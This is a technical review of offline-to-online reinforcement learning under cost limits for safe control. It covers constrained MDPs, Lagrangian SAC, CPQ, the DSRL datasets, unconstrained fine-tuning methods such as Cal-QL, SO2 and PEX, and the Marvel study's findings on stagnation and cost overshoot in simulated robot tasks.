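# Why offline-to-online reinforcement learning transfers poorly to safe control

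## Constrained reinforcement learning, offline training and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act well by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot, and chooses an action, such as the force on a motor. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, a rule that is now usually represented by a neural network. Training adjusts this network to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

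Learning by trial and error is slow and can damage real machines. Offline reinforcement learning avoids it by training the policy on a fixed dataset of recorded steps, without interacting with the environment. Offline-to-online (O2O) reinforcement learning then continues training that policy in the environment. Researchers designed most O2O methods only to achieve a high reward. Safe control also requires keeping some kind of harm or wear within a limit, and several O2O methods that work well without such a limit perform poorly with one. The explanation starts with how researchers formulate the limit, because online and offline methods enforce it in very different ways.

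### Reward, cost and the limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons against discouraging harm by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty size, so the designer has to guess. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may prevent it from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. The paper adds that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which less harm brings no useful gain. Unlike a penalty, a threshold on harm can represent that point.

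They recommended a framework from operations research, the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c and a cost limit d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The cost is a second number that the environment returns at every step. It is never negative, and it stays apart from the reward. For a policy π, the expected return R(π) is the average total reward of an episode, and the expected cumulative cost C(π) is the average total cost. The task is then:

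maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 40 in the other half satisfies a limit of 20. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) calls this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. All the methods below address soft constraints.

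Papers also differ in how they add up the costs. Some use the plain sum, while others multiply a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant steps count for less. The two totals are on different scales. For example, a cost of 1 at each of 250 steps comes to 250 as a plain sum and about 92 with γ = 0.99. Benchmarks usually state the limit as a plain sum per episode, while the networks that predict future cost usually predict the discounted total.

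BallCircle, a small simulated task, illustrates this. It is one of 16 environments that Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, built on a free physics engine. The agent controls a two-dimensional force that rolls a ball on a plane, and the ball should travel clockwise around a circle. The reward at each step grows with the ball's speed and its closeness to the circle. The cost is 1 for each step the ball spends outside a safety zone between two boundaries and 0 for each step inside. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in this family of tasks the safe region is smaller than the target circle, so the highest-reward path runs partly outside it. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, and Gronauer's default cost limit per episode is 25. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement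 Learning via Policy Finetuning*, whose experiments are the main evidence on O2O learning under a constraint, use a limit of 20, which lets the ball spend 8% of a full-length episode outside the zone on average.

The cost limit in BallCircle constrains the learner, but a policy can obey it and lose little reward. Gronauer ran TRPO, a learner that ignores cost, and its average cost was 3.19 times the limit of 25, or about 80 steps outside the safe region per episode. With an adjustable weight on cost, the same learner kept 96% of that reward at 0.97 times the limit. These figures come from the best of several parameter settings, and Gronauer measured safety only at the end of training, so they exclude earlier violations.

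### Learning under a limit online

The adjustable weight needs two predictions to work with. A reward critic, Q_r(s, a), is a network that predicts the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A cost critic, Q_c(s, a), predicts the total future cost in the same way. Neither has to wait for the end of an episode. After a step from s to s′ with cost c, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards the target

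c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. The reward critic follows the same rule with r in place of c. Since the target contains the critic's own prediction for the next step, an error about one state spreads backwards to the states that lead to it.

The standard method for weighing the two predictions replaces the constrained problem with a single objective:

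minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π:  R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost relative to reward, and the bracketed term is the cost minus the limit. Suppose the policy is fixed first and λ is then chosen to minimize the objective. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers the objective without bound, so no violating policy can be a solution. If the policy is under the limit, the bracketed term is negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and the objective equals the reward. The formula above reverses this order, with λ on the outside, which needs justification. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification, which is that both orders have the same solution if the learner may mix several policies at random and at least one policy is strictly under the limit. At that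 solution, either the cost is exactly at the limit or λ is zero.

In practice the policy and the multiplier take turns. The policy network takes a step towards a higher objective, and then the multiplier moves by dual ascent:

λ_new = λ_old + η (C(π) − d), and never below zero

with a small step size η. Take d = 20 and η = 0.001. A policy whose episodes cost 80 on average raises λ by 0.06 at each update, so ten updates lift it from 0 to 0.6. If the cost then drops to 10, λ falls by only 0.01 at a time and needs sixty updates to return to zero. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past excess. It rises late when the cost jumps, and it stays high for some time after the cost has come down. Gronauer saw the resulting oscillation around the limit in several tasks, and some researchers have replaced dual ascent with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering, to dampen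 it. Nor does λ have a natural scale: multiply every reward by ten, and the λ that strikes the same balance is ten times larger too.

The usual online learner for O2O work under constraints is SAC-Lag. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, including steps that older versions of the policy took. SAC-Lag adds a cost critic and a multiplier. For states drawn from the buffer, it adjusts the policy to make the following quantity small:

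α log π(a|s) − [Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)]

The logarithmic term is large when the policy concentrates on a few actions, so keeping it small preserves some randomness and therefore exploration. The coefficient α sets the weight of this term. The bracketed expression favours actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward. Only differences between actions matter here, so the policy's choice would not change if the cost critic overestimated every action in a state by the same amount.

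The multiplier's update, in contrast, depends on comparing an absolute cost with the limit, so it needs current information. The software released with the benchmark in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains SAC-Lag's critics on both old and new steps but updates the multiplier using only episodes from the current policy. Even so, Xu and colleagues stress that a method of this kind satisfies the limit only in the long run and offers no guarantee while the agent is still learning.

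### Why offline training needs pessimism

When the same critics are trained offline, the training target includes the value of a′, an action that the policy would choose, but the dataset may contain nothing like a′ for states like s′. Such an action is out of distribution. The network still outputs a value for it, and the dataset has no step that could show the value is wrong. The errors go in both directions, but policy training maximizes the predicted value, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated. An online agent would try the action, get less than the critic predicted, and correct the critic. Offline, the overestimate goes uncorrected and spreads to the values of earlier states.

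A cost critic fails in the opposite direction, with the policy moving towards actions whose predicted cost is too low. Liu and colleagues observe in their transformer paper that a constant error in the estimated return does not change which policy is best. A cost estimate, however, must be compared with a fixed limit, so even a small error makes the policy unsafe if the estimate is too low, or overly cautious if it is too high.

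Most offline methods are pessimistic about out-of-distribution actions, giving them a lower reward estimate, a higher cost estimate, or both, than the network would otherwise predict. Other methods keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Either way, the learner has three competing aims, which *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists as satisfying the constraint, maximising reward and staying near the data.

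The conflict is sharpest when the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour. As Xu and colleagues argue, a policy that matches such data also reproduces the unsafe behaviour, so it may break the cost limit. Deleting the unsafe trajectories would remove the conflict, but also many of the highest-reward steps.

BEAR-Lag adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit to BEAR, an offline method that keeps the policy's actions statistically close to those in the dataset. A separate multiplier enforces closeness to the data. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the two multipliers rose alternately until the reward had little influence on the policy.

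### How CPQ works

Xu and colleagues designed constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) to avoid this conflict. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe, so one test covers both kinds.

Before the main training, CPQ fits a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, to the dataset. One network compresses an action, given its state, into a short code, and the other rebuilds the action from the code. For actions typical of the data, the distribution of the code stays close to a standard bell curve. For unusual actions it deviates more, and CPQ marks an action as out of distribution when the deviation exceeds a set threshold. The main training then repeats four steps.

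1. For recorded states, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and keeps those that the autoencoder marks as out of distribution.
2. It trains the cost critic on the recorded steps in the usual way, but subtracts from the loss a term ψ Q_c(s, ã), where ã stands for the marked actions. Because training makes the loss small, this pushes their predicted cost up. The weight ψ can adjust itself, and it stops growing once the predicted cost of the marked actions exceeds 1.5 times the limit.
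3. It trains the reward critic towards r + γ Q_r(s′, a′) if the predicted cost of a′ is within the limit. If the predicted cost is above the limit, the second term drops out and only r remains.
4. It adjusts the policy to maximise Q_r(s, a), again counting an action as worth zero if its predicted cost is above the limit.

In their summary of the first step, Chen and colleagues say that the autoencoder generates the out-of-distribution actions, but in the original algorithm it only sorts actions that the policy proposes. The penalty therefore applies to unfamiliar actions that the policy is likely to take, and cost estimates for the rest of the action space are extrapolated. The zero in the last two steps is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues stipulate.

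None of these steps uses a multiplier to weigh cost against reward. Xu and colleagues tried a Lagrangian policy update with the raised cost critic and found that it worked poorly. They call that critic "distorted" because the cost added to the marked actions also raises its predictions for neighbouring actions at the edge of the data. The marking sometimes catches ordinary actions too, and they blame this for policies whose costs end up well below the limit. CPQ can use a distorted critic because it only checks whether each prediction is above or below the limit. SAC-Lag subtracts λ Q_c directly, so it responds to every difference in predicted cost between two actions, including the differences that the penalty created. An online SAC-Lag learner that inherits CPQ's networks will therefore use the cost critic in a Lagrangian update, which Xu and colleagues had tried and abandoned.

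### The DSRL datasets

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots with a limit on motor torque. Half of their data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than BEAR-Lag while staying within the limit. A broader test had to wait for common datasets, because D4RL, the standard offline collection at the time, did not include costs.

Liu and colleagues filled the gap with DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators, including Bullet-Safety-Gym. They trained several online safe-learning algorithms on each task under varying cost limits, pooled the trajectories, and removed some of those with nearly the same total reward and cost. The data for each task range from cautious to reckless behaviour and record the cost of every step separately from the reward. DSRL is still the usual benchmark. Hu and colleagues,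 for example, evaluated their 2026 method on the same 38 tasks.

On BallCircle, Liu and colleagues averaged each method's results over cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. CPQ scored 0.64 on a reward scale that runs from the lowest return recorded for the task (0) to the highest (1), and its cost was 0.76 times the limit. BEAR-Lag scored 0.86, at 3.09 times the limit. Of the seven methods compared, only CPQ and plain imitation of the safe trajectories stayed under the limit on this task. CPQ was erratic on other tasks. Its cost reached 12.5 times the limit in one where a simulated car has to press buttons among obstacles, while in the driving simulator it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute both extremes to errors in the cost critic. BallCircle is therefore one of CPQ's better tasks, and problems that appear there after the switch to online learning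 are hard to explain by an unsafe starting policy.

### Whether the offline stage included the cost

An O2O learner can face a constraint in two different situations. In the first, the offline stage has already used the recorded costs, as in CPQ and BEAR-Lag. Fine-tuning then starts with a policy trained under the cost limit and with both critics in place, although pessimism has biased their estimates. Chen and colleagues study this situation.

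In the other case, the offline stage uses only reward, and the constraint is added later. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by adjusting a reward-trained policy with examples of preferred low-cost and rejected high-cost trajectories, though it does so entirely offline. A policy trained only on reward comes without a cost critic, so the learner must train one from new experience, or from the old dataset if it includes costs.

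Whether such a policy starts out safe depends largely on the data. Liu and colleagues trained three reward-only offline methods on two running tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a drone. On the full datasets, the methods' average costs were 1.08, 3.58 and 4.2 times the limit. After the researchers removed the trajectories that combined high reward with a cost above the limit, the averages fell to 0.28, 0.97 and 0.85. A policy trained without cost information can therefore be safe when the highest-reward behaviour in its data is also safe. In real data it may not be, as when a driver saves time by speeding.

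### Why combine the two stages

An agent that learns under a constraint from scratch violates it many times first. All five algorithms that Gronauer tested violated constraints during training. These violations don't matter in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expect that tasks involving people, or very complex systems, will be too hard to simulate well, which will push training into the real world. Offline training causes no violations because the agent takes no actions while it trains. However, the resulting policy can be only about as good as the dataset allows, and pessimism tends to keep it further below the constraint's limit than it needs to be.

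BallCircle shows roughly how large that loss can be. Chen and colleagues started with a CPQ policy that had an average return of 166 and a cost of 11, against a limit of 20. After 500 policy updates with their own fine-tuning method, the return had risen to about 604, with the cost just within the limit. Constrained O2O learning is meant to close such a gap with few interactions, starting from a policy that already behaves acceptably so that the agent skips the most dangerous part of learning. Liu and colleagues listed safe adaptation from a few online samples among the field's open problems in their 2023 benchmark paper. The simplest approach is a warm start, in which SAC-Lag begins with the unchanged offline policy and critics. In BallCircle, this ended with less reward than SAC-Lag reached from randomly initialized networks.

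## What methods built for reward alone assume

Warm starts can also fail when there is no cost limit. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a policy offline for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, then continued training it with plain SAC. When SAC used only newly collected steps, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same sudden drop at the start of fine-tuning.

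Most unconstrained O2O methods are designed to prevent or shorten this drop. They are based on different explanations of its cause, and they differ in which of the offline policy, critics and data the learner keeps.

### Why performance drops

Lee and colleagues blame a shift in the data. The offline policy does not act exactly like the policy that produced the dataset, so it soon reaches states and takes actions that the dataset lacks. The critic's errors on these states and actions spread to earlier states, as in offline training, and the policy changes in a more or less arbitrary direction. The shift is largest when the offline policy is much better than the recorded behaviour, or when a single policy produced all the data.

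If this is right, a critic that is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions should help. Lee and colleagues tested this with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the critic's values for the policy's own actions and raises them for recorded actions. They fine-tuned the same policies once with the CQL critic and once with a critic trained without pessimism. Both critics worked about equally well on data from random actions, which cover the action space broadly. On data from more skilled policies, fine-tuning with the non-pessimistic critic lost the good starting policy, and the average return at one point fell to zero.

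Pessimism can cause a drop too. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied a robot arm that had to pick up an object using camera images. After offline training, CQL's critic had values far below the true returns, and fine-tuning made the policy much worse before improving it. Suppose the offline policy's action in some state is worth 50, but the critic values it at 5. The agent tries a worse action, worth 20, and the critic raises its value for that action towards 20. The policy then switches to the worse action and keeps choosing it until new experience has also corrected the value of the better one. Nakamoto and colleagues call this "unlearning". In their experiment, the policy recovered while the critic's values rose to the true range.

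Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found errors of a different kind. They ran offline-trained policies with some added noise and compared the critics' estimates with the returns that followed, using the error of an online SAC critic as the baseline. CQL and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, usually overestimated, while EDAC, which uses an ensemble of critics, underestimated. Within short stretches of an episode, the critics from all three offline methods also ranked state-action pairs less accurately than the SAC critic did, although the policies performed about equally well.

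The two findings about CQL can both be true because they come from different tasks and samples. Nakamoto and colleagues averaged the critic's values over recorded steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues examined values on new steps. A critic can underestimate values on its training data and still overestimate them elsewhere. Errors in how it ranks actions are harder to correct than errors in the overall level of its values, because raising or lowering all the values leaves the ranking unchanged.

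### Repairing the critics and the replay

Lee and colleagues changed both the data and the critics. Their balanced replay trains a network to estimate

w(s, a) = d_on(s, a) / d_off(s, a)

which is how common a state-action pair is in new experience relative to the dataset. The learner then draws each stored step with a probability proportional to w. Old steps that resemble the current policy's behaviour come up often, and the others rarely. This is a compromise between using only new steps, which caused the collapse on HalfCheetah, and sampling uniformly from one shared buffer, which was stable but slow because old steps far outnumbered new ones. For the critics, they trained several CQL agents separately and averaged them. One critic may overrate an unfamiliar action by accident, but the average is less likely to. The protection is incomplete: according to *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement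 Learning* (2023), a policy can still collapse when the learner uses a learned mix of old and new data.

Cal-QL, or calibrated Q-learning, keeps CQL's pessimism but sets a floor under it. In each state, CQL adds the following penalty to the critic's loss:

average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions

Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in the first average with

max( Q(s, a), V^μ(s) )

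where V^μ(s) is the expected return of a reference policy μ from state s. In practice μ is the policy that collected the data, and the return that a recorded trajectory went on to earn serves as the estimate of V^μ(s). Once Q(s, a) is below V^μ(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so the downward push stops. The aim is a critic that satisfies

average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions ≥ V^μ(s)

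in every recorded state. Neural networks don't guarantee this for each state, though Nakamoto and colleagues found that it held well enough on average. If the reference value in the example above were 40, the critic would have kept the good action near 40 or higher, and the action worth 20 would not have looked attractive.

Their analysis shows why a critic needs both pessimism and a floor. Regret is the gap between the best possible return, V*, and the return of the current policy π_k, summed over all rounds k of fine-tuning. It splits into two sums:

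Σ (V* − max_a Q_k) + Σ (max_a Q_k − V^π_k)

The first sum is large when the critic's values are too low, and calibration limits it. The second is large when the values are too high, and pessimism reduces it.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 tasks, including maze navigation, kitchen chores and manipulation with a robotic hand. Fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 out of 100. CQL went from 42 to 71 when it kept its penalty during fine-tuning. Most of Cal-QL's advantage came from narrow datasets. On a broad maze dataset, the critic's values seldom fell below the floor, and the two methods did about equally well.

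The same experiments included a close counterpart of the BallCircle warm start. After CQL pretraining, fine-tuning with plain SAC on old and new data lowered the average score from 42 to 29, and the score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0. Without pretraining, SAC reached 23 with the same kind of mixed data and 4 with no offline data. A warm start without a constraint therefore lost much of the offline policy's performance but still ended slightly ahead of starting afresh, whereas in BallCircle it ended behind.

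SO2, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves offline pessimism as it is and tries to correct the critic faster. It adds random noise ε to the next action in the training target:

r + γ Q(s′, a′ + ε)

(SAC's entropy term is left out here.) The noise averages the critic over neighbouring actions, which flattens narrow peaks where a single action has a falsely high value. SO2 also makes ten updates after each new step instead of one. Its average score over twelve D4RL datasets for three simulated robots rose from 76.1 to 98.9 within 100,000 steps, on a scale where 100 is expert level. Balanced replay with the pessimistic ensemble went from 48.4 to 75.9. SO2 started and ended highest, but it gained 22.8 points, less than the other method's 27.5.

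The noise needs careful tuning. On the Walker2d robot, the average score was 95.4 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. It fell to 80.8 with half as much noise and to 82.5 with one and a half times as much. Most of that difference came from the dataset of random behaviour, where the score was 62.9 at the best setting and below 25 at the others.

### Keeping only some parts of the offline stage

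Another way to avoid ruining the offline policy is to stop training it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (JSRL), Uchendu and colleagues (2022) let a frozen guide policy act for the first h steps of an episode, then a new policy takes over. At first h is nearly the whole episode, so the new policy only has to learn the end of the task from good starting states. Each time the two together perform well enough, h shrinks, until the new policy handles the whole episode.

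In policy expansion (PEX), by Haichao Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), the frozen offline policy and a new one both propose an action at every step. The agent chooses proposal i with probability

exp( Q(s, a_i) / T ) / Σ_j exp( Q(s, a_j) / T )

where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the critic gives the two proposals values of 10 and 8, the agent takes the first 88% of the time with T = 1 and 62% of the time with T = 4. The offline policy therefore dominates wherever the critic rates it higher, and the new one gradually takes over elsewhere. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, PEX went from 46.0 to 75.6, the largest gain of the six methods they ran. It still relies on the critic's values for the choice, so an inherited ranking error can make it pick the worse proposal.

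Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed RLPD in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Instead of reusing a policy and critics trained offline, it trains random networks from scratch on batches that are half offline data and half online data. It makes many updates per step and uses layer normalisation and a critic ensemble to keep them stable. RLPD has no offline policy to lose, but the agent has to begin with a poor policy. When Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same critic design and 20 updates per step, Cal-QL generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final score, with lower regret.

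*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), which keeps the offline policy and critics but drops the offline dataset. The offline policy first runs unchanged for a short warm-up to fill the replay buffer. Ordinary online learning then starts from the offline-trained networks and uses only online data. The warm-up provides some data on the rewards the offline policy actually receives, so the critics can train on it before the policy starts to change.

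### The field in 2025 and 2026

The early drop in performance remains an open problem. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a catastrophic loss of performance as usual at the start of fine-tuning. Researchers also have not settled on what to keep from the offline stage. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) notes that methods that only preload the dataset, such as RLPD, often do worse than methods with offline pretraining, especially on harder tasks.

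Methods differ in how they treat old and new data. According to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (2025), PEX and Cal-QL split each batch equally between the two, while some other methods apply the offline penalty only to old steps. In *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lee and Park (2026) replace the fixed ratio with sampling based on how closely stored data match the current policy.

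*From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation* (Zu et al., ICML 2026) introduces DARE, which compares each step with a model of the recorded behaviour and relaxes the offline constraint only for steps that depart from that behaviour. DARE does not distinguish between old and new steps, because a new step can closely resemble the recorded behaviour, particularly early in fine-tuning, and an old step can suit the new policy. On D4RL, DARE made fine-tuning more stable and reached higher final scores than strong O2O baselines.

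StratDiff, apparently an earlier version of DARE, makes such a comparison. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) train a diffusion model to imitate the actions in the dataset. During fine-tuning, the model proposes an action for every state in a batch, and the critic steers the proposals towards high values. StratDiff then ranks the steps by how far the stored action is from the proposed one. If half of the batch came from the dataset, StratDiff treats the half with the smallest distances as offline-like, regardless of where each step came from. When StratDiff runs on top of Cal-QL, the offline-like half keeps the pessimistic penalty and the other half trains without it.

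A second line of work changes or supplements the critic inherited from offline training. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) proposes re-evaluating the pessimistic critic optimistically before fine-tuning. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, add a new critic instead. Their method, OPT, collects some new steps with the offline policy, trains the new critic on these and the dataset, and then guides the policy with a combination of both critics, weighted according to a schedule.

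Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped the offline critic in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (August 2026). Their method, CFP, trains the policy offline only to imitate the dataset. A new critic then trains on the same dataset for 10,000 updates, about 30 seconds on their hardware, while the policy begins to follow the critic. After this warm-up, online learning continues with the offline data in the buffer. They added CFP to four existing algorithms and tested them on simulated manipulation tasks. The clearest gains came in hard tasks with three cubes and in a puzzle task, where one algorithm's success rate rose from below 0.4 to about 0.7. On a second benchmark, Robomimic, most results were about the same with and without CFP.

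Li and colleagues conclude that a reused offline critic retains "considerable bias". Their direct evidence is a toy problem with 16 states, where they deliberately made the dataset's values differ from the true ones. The new critic stayed closer to the true values than the reused one throughout fine-tuning. This confirms that a large bias can persist but does not measure the bias on the robot tasks. On one of the three-cube tasks, the new critic's values rose quickly while the reused critic's stayed low, but there were no true values for comparison. CFP also changes the offline policy, which learns purely by imitation instead of from a critic, so the gains may not come from the new critic alone. Li and colleagues suggest that discarding the critic helps most when its values fit the online task badly, and they leave a test for such cases to future work.

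Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why the same choice works on one task and fails on another. They argue that fine-tuning should preserve whichever is better, the pretrained policy or the dataset, while leaving the networks free enough to learn. The results agreed with this principle in 45 of 63 cases and went the opposite way in 3. The methods above make the following choices:

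| Method | Offline policy | Offline critics | Offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced replay and ensemble | Several, merged | Several, averaged | Replayed if close to new experience |
| Cal-QL | Kept | Kept, with a floor | Mixed with new data |
| SO2 | Kept | Kept, corrected by frequent updates | Kept in the buffer |
| JSRL | Frozen as a guide | Not required | Not required |
| PEX | Frozen beside a new policy | Kept | Half of each batch |
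| RLPD | None | None | Half of each batch |
| WSRL | Kept | Kept, after a warm-up | Dropped |
| OPT | Kept | Combined with a new critic | Kept |
| DARE | Kept | Kept | Constraint depends on each step |
| CFP | Kept, from imitation only | None | Kept in the buffer |

### Four shared premises

All of these methods maximise a single quantity, the return. Cal-QL's floor, PEX's choice between two proposals, JSRL's test for shortening the guide's turn and the advice to preserve the better of policy and dataset all depend on comparing one number with another. With a cost limit, one option can be better on reward and the other on cost. A floor that corrects a pessimistic reward critic would also have to become a ceiling for a pessimistic cost critic.

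They also assume that overestimating an untried action leads to nothing worse than a bad trial, which later updates will correct. SO2 relies on this most openly, since it adds noise to make the policy explore actions that the offline critic rated low and updates frequently to correct mistakes quickly. RLPD and CFP rely on it when they start with critics that have learned little or nothing. PEX relies on it whenever it tries the new policy's proposed action based on an inherited value estimate. Balanced replay and Cal-QL depend on it less because they keep some pessimism at the start, but they too rely on new experience to correct the remaining errors. Under a cost limit, the trial itself may cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent, before any update can correct the estimate.

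Methods built for reward alone assume that a temporary drop in performance is acceptable if the policy recovers. The comparisons of SO2, PEX and CFP put most weight on final scores and learning speed. Nakamoto and colleagues do count early losses, using regret averaged over fine-tuning on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Cal-QL's regret was 0.22, against 0.41 for CQL. But a run that scored nothing for the first tenth of fine-tuning and the maximum thereafter would have a regret of only 0.10. WSRL, JSRL and DARE are designed to keep the drop small, but none rules it out. In *State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xiao and colleagues ask for fine-tuning that stays suitable for high-risk settings. Later gains can make up for lost reward, but staying under the cost limit later does not undo the harm from an earlier violation.

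Finally, these methods assume that no multiplier needs a starting value. They carry over only policies, critics and datasets. The researcher sets their coefficients, such as the weight on CQL's penalty, the temperature in PEX and the share of old data in a batch, in advance or changes them by a simple rule, and none of them has to converge to a value that keeps a second quantity within a limit. A constrained learner needs a multiplier λ that suits its policy and critics from the first online update, and an offline method such as CPQ does not produce one.

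## What happens when a cost limit is added

Chen, Deng and colleagues added a cost critic and a multiplier to several of these reward-only methods and tested them on tasks with a cost limit (*MARVEL*, preprint 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026). Most did badly, and the researchers proposed their own method, Marvel, as the remedy. Much of the evidence that O2O methods transfer poorly to safe control comes from this study's results.

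### The set-up

The comparison covers ten simulated tasks. Seven come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" runs along a track or follows a circle. The other three (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer) come from Safety-Gymnasium. In these three, a robot earns reward for moving forward quickly and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit.

The cost limit is 20 per episode in every task, so it is stricter in tasks with longer episodes. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the limit allows 20% of the steps in a 100-step BallRun episode to be unsafe, but only 2% in a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode. For BallCircle, Chen and colleagues list episodes of 200 steps instead of Gronauer's 250, so the limit there allows 10%.

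CPQ trained the offline policy and critics, and SAC-Lag did the online learning. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds. The agent ran three episodes between policy updates, which is about 600 steps in BallCircle. At that rate, the 500 updates of a BallCircle run take 300,000 steps. However, Chen and colleagues give a total of 120,000, enough for only 200 updates, and their pseudocode has several updates after every episode. The exact amount of interaction is therefore uncertain, but by any of these counts it is small compared with the 1.5 million steps that Chen and colleagues say Liu and colleagues used for online learning on the same task.

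Marvel retrains both critics on the offline data, then starts SAC-Lag from these critics and the offline policy. It sets the Lagrange multiplier with an adaptive PID controller instead of dual ascent. The main baselines are the plain warm start, SAC-Lag from scratch, and constrained versions of JSRL, PEX and SO2. The learning curves leave out the starting point, so readers can see a sudden change in the first few updates only by comparing the curves with the offline policy's scores.

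### Stagnation and overshoot

In BallCircle, the warm start's return fell from the offline policy's 166 to 54.7 after 100 updates, and its cost fell from 11 to 0, leaving the cost allowance unused. By update 500 the return had recovered to 176.6, barely above its level before fine-tuning. Marvel found a good policy within 15 updates, or about 9,000 steps, and ended with a return of 603.9 and a cost of 19.8.

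Chen and colleagues call the warm start's behaviour "inertia". In their account, offline training makes the policy cautious, so it explores little, and its cost stays far below the limit while its reward stays low. This fits the policy at update 100 well, but excessive caution can't fully explain the end of the run. By then the cost had risen to 18.5, nearly all that was permitted, and the return was still less than a third of Marvel's.

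HalfCheetah had the opposite problem. The offline policy had a return of 113 and a cost of 17. After a warm start, the return rose to 1,695.9, but the cost rose to 180.5, nine times the limit. Further training reduced the cost to 15.4, but the return also fell, to 974.1. Marvel finished with a return of 1,544.8 and a cost of 20.0.

When a cost limit is added, online fine-tuning can fail in two ways, stagnation and overshoot. In stagnation, the cost stays well under the limit, but the return stops improving or even drops below that of the offline policy. In overshoot, the average cost rises above the limit, either for part of the training or until the end. Stagnation wastes the offline stage but does no harm, while overshoot does harm even if the final policy is safe. The remedies conflict, because a stagnating learner needs to explore more and an overshooting one needs to be more cautious.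 In Marvel, for example, the retrained critics encourage exploration, and the cost spikes in the first updates before the controller brings it back down.

The same method could fail in different ways on different tasks. The warm start, for example, stagnated in one and overshot in another. JSRL and PEX often failed to control costs even though their returns were near zero, and PEX's results also varied widely between seeds. SO2 was the best of the adapted methods, but it did well in some tasks and poorly in others.

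The table gives return and cost for six tasks, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with Marvel.

| Task | Steps per episode | Offline CPQ policy (return / cost) | Marvel (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 200 | 166.0 / 11.0 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 100 | 262.0 / 3.0 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 200 | 265.0 / 14.0 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 200 | 544.0 / 72.0 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
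| AntCircle | 500 | 4.0 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 |

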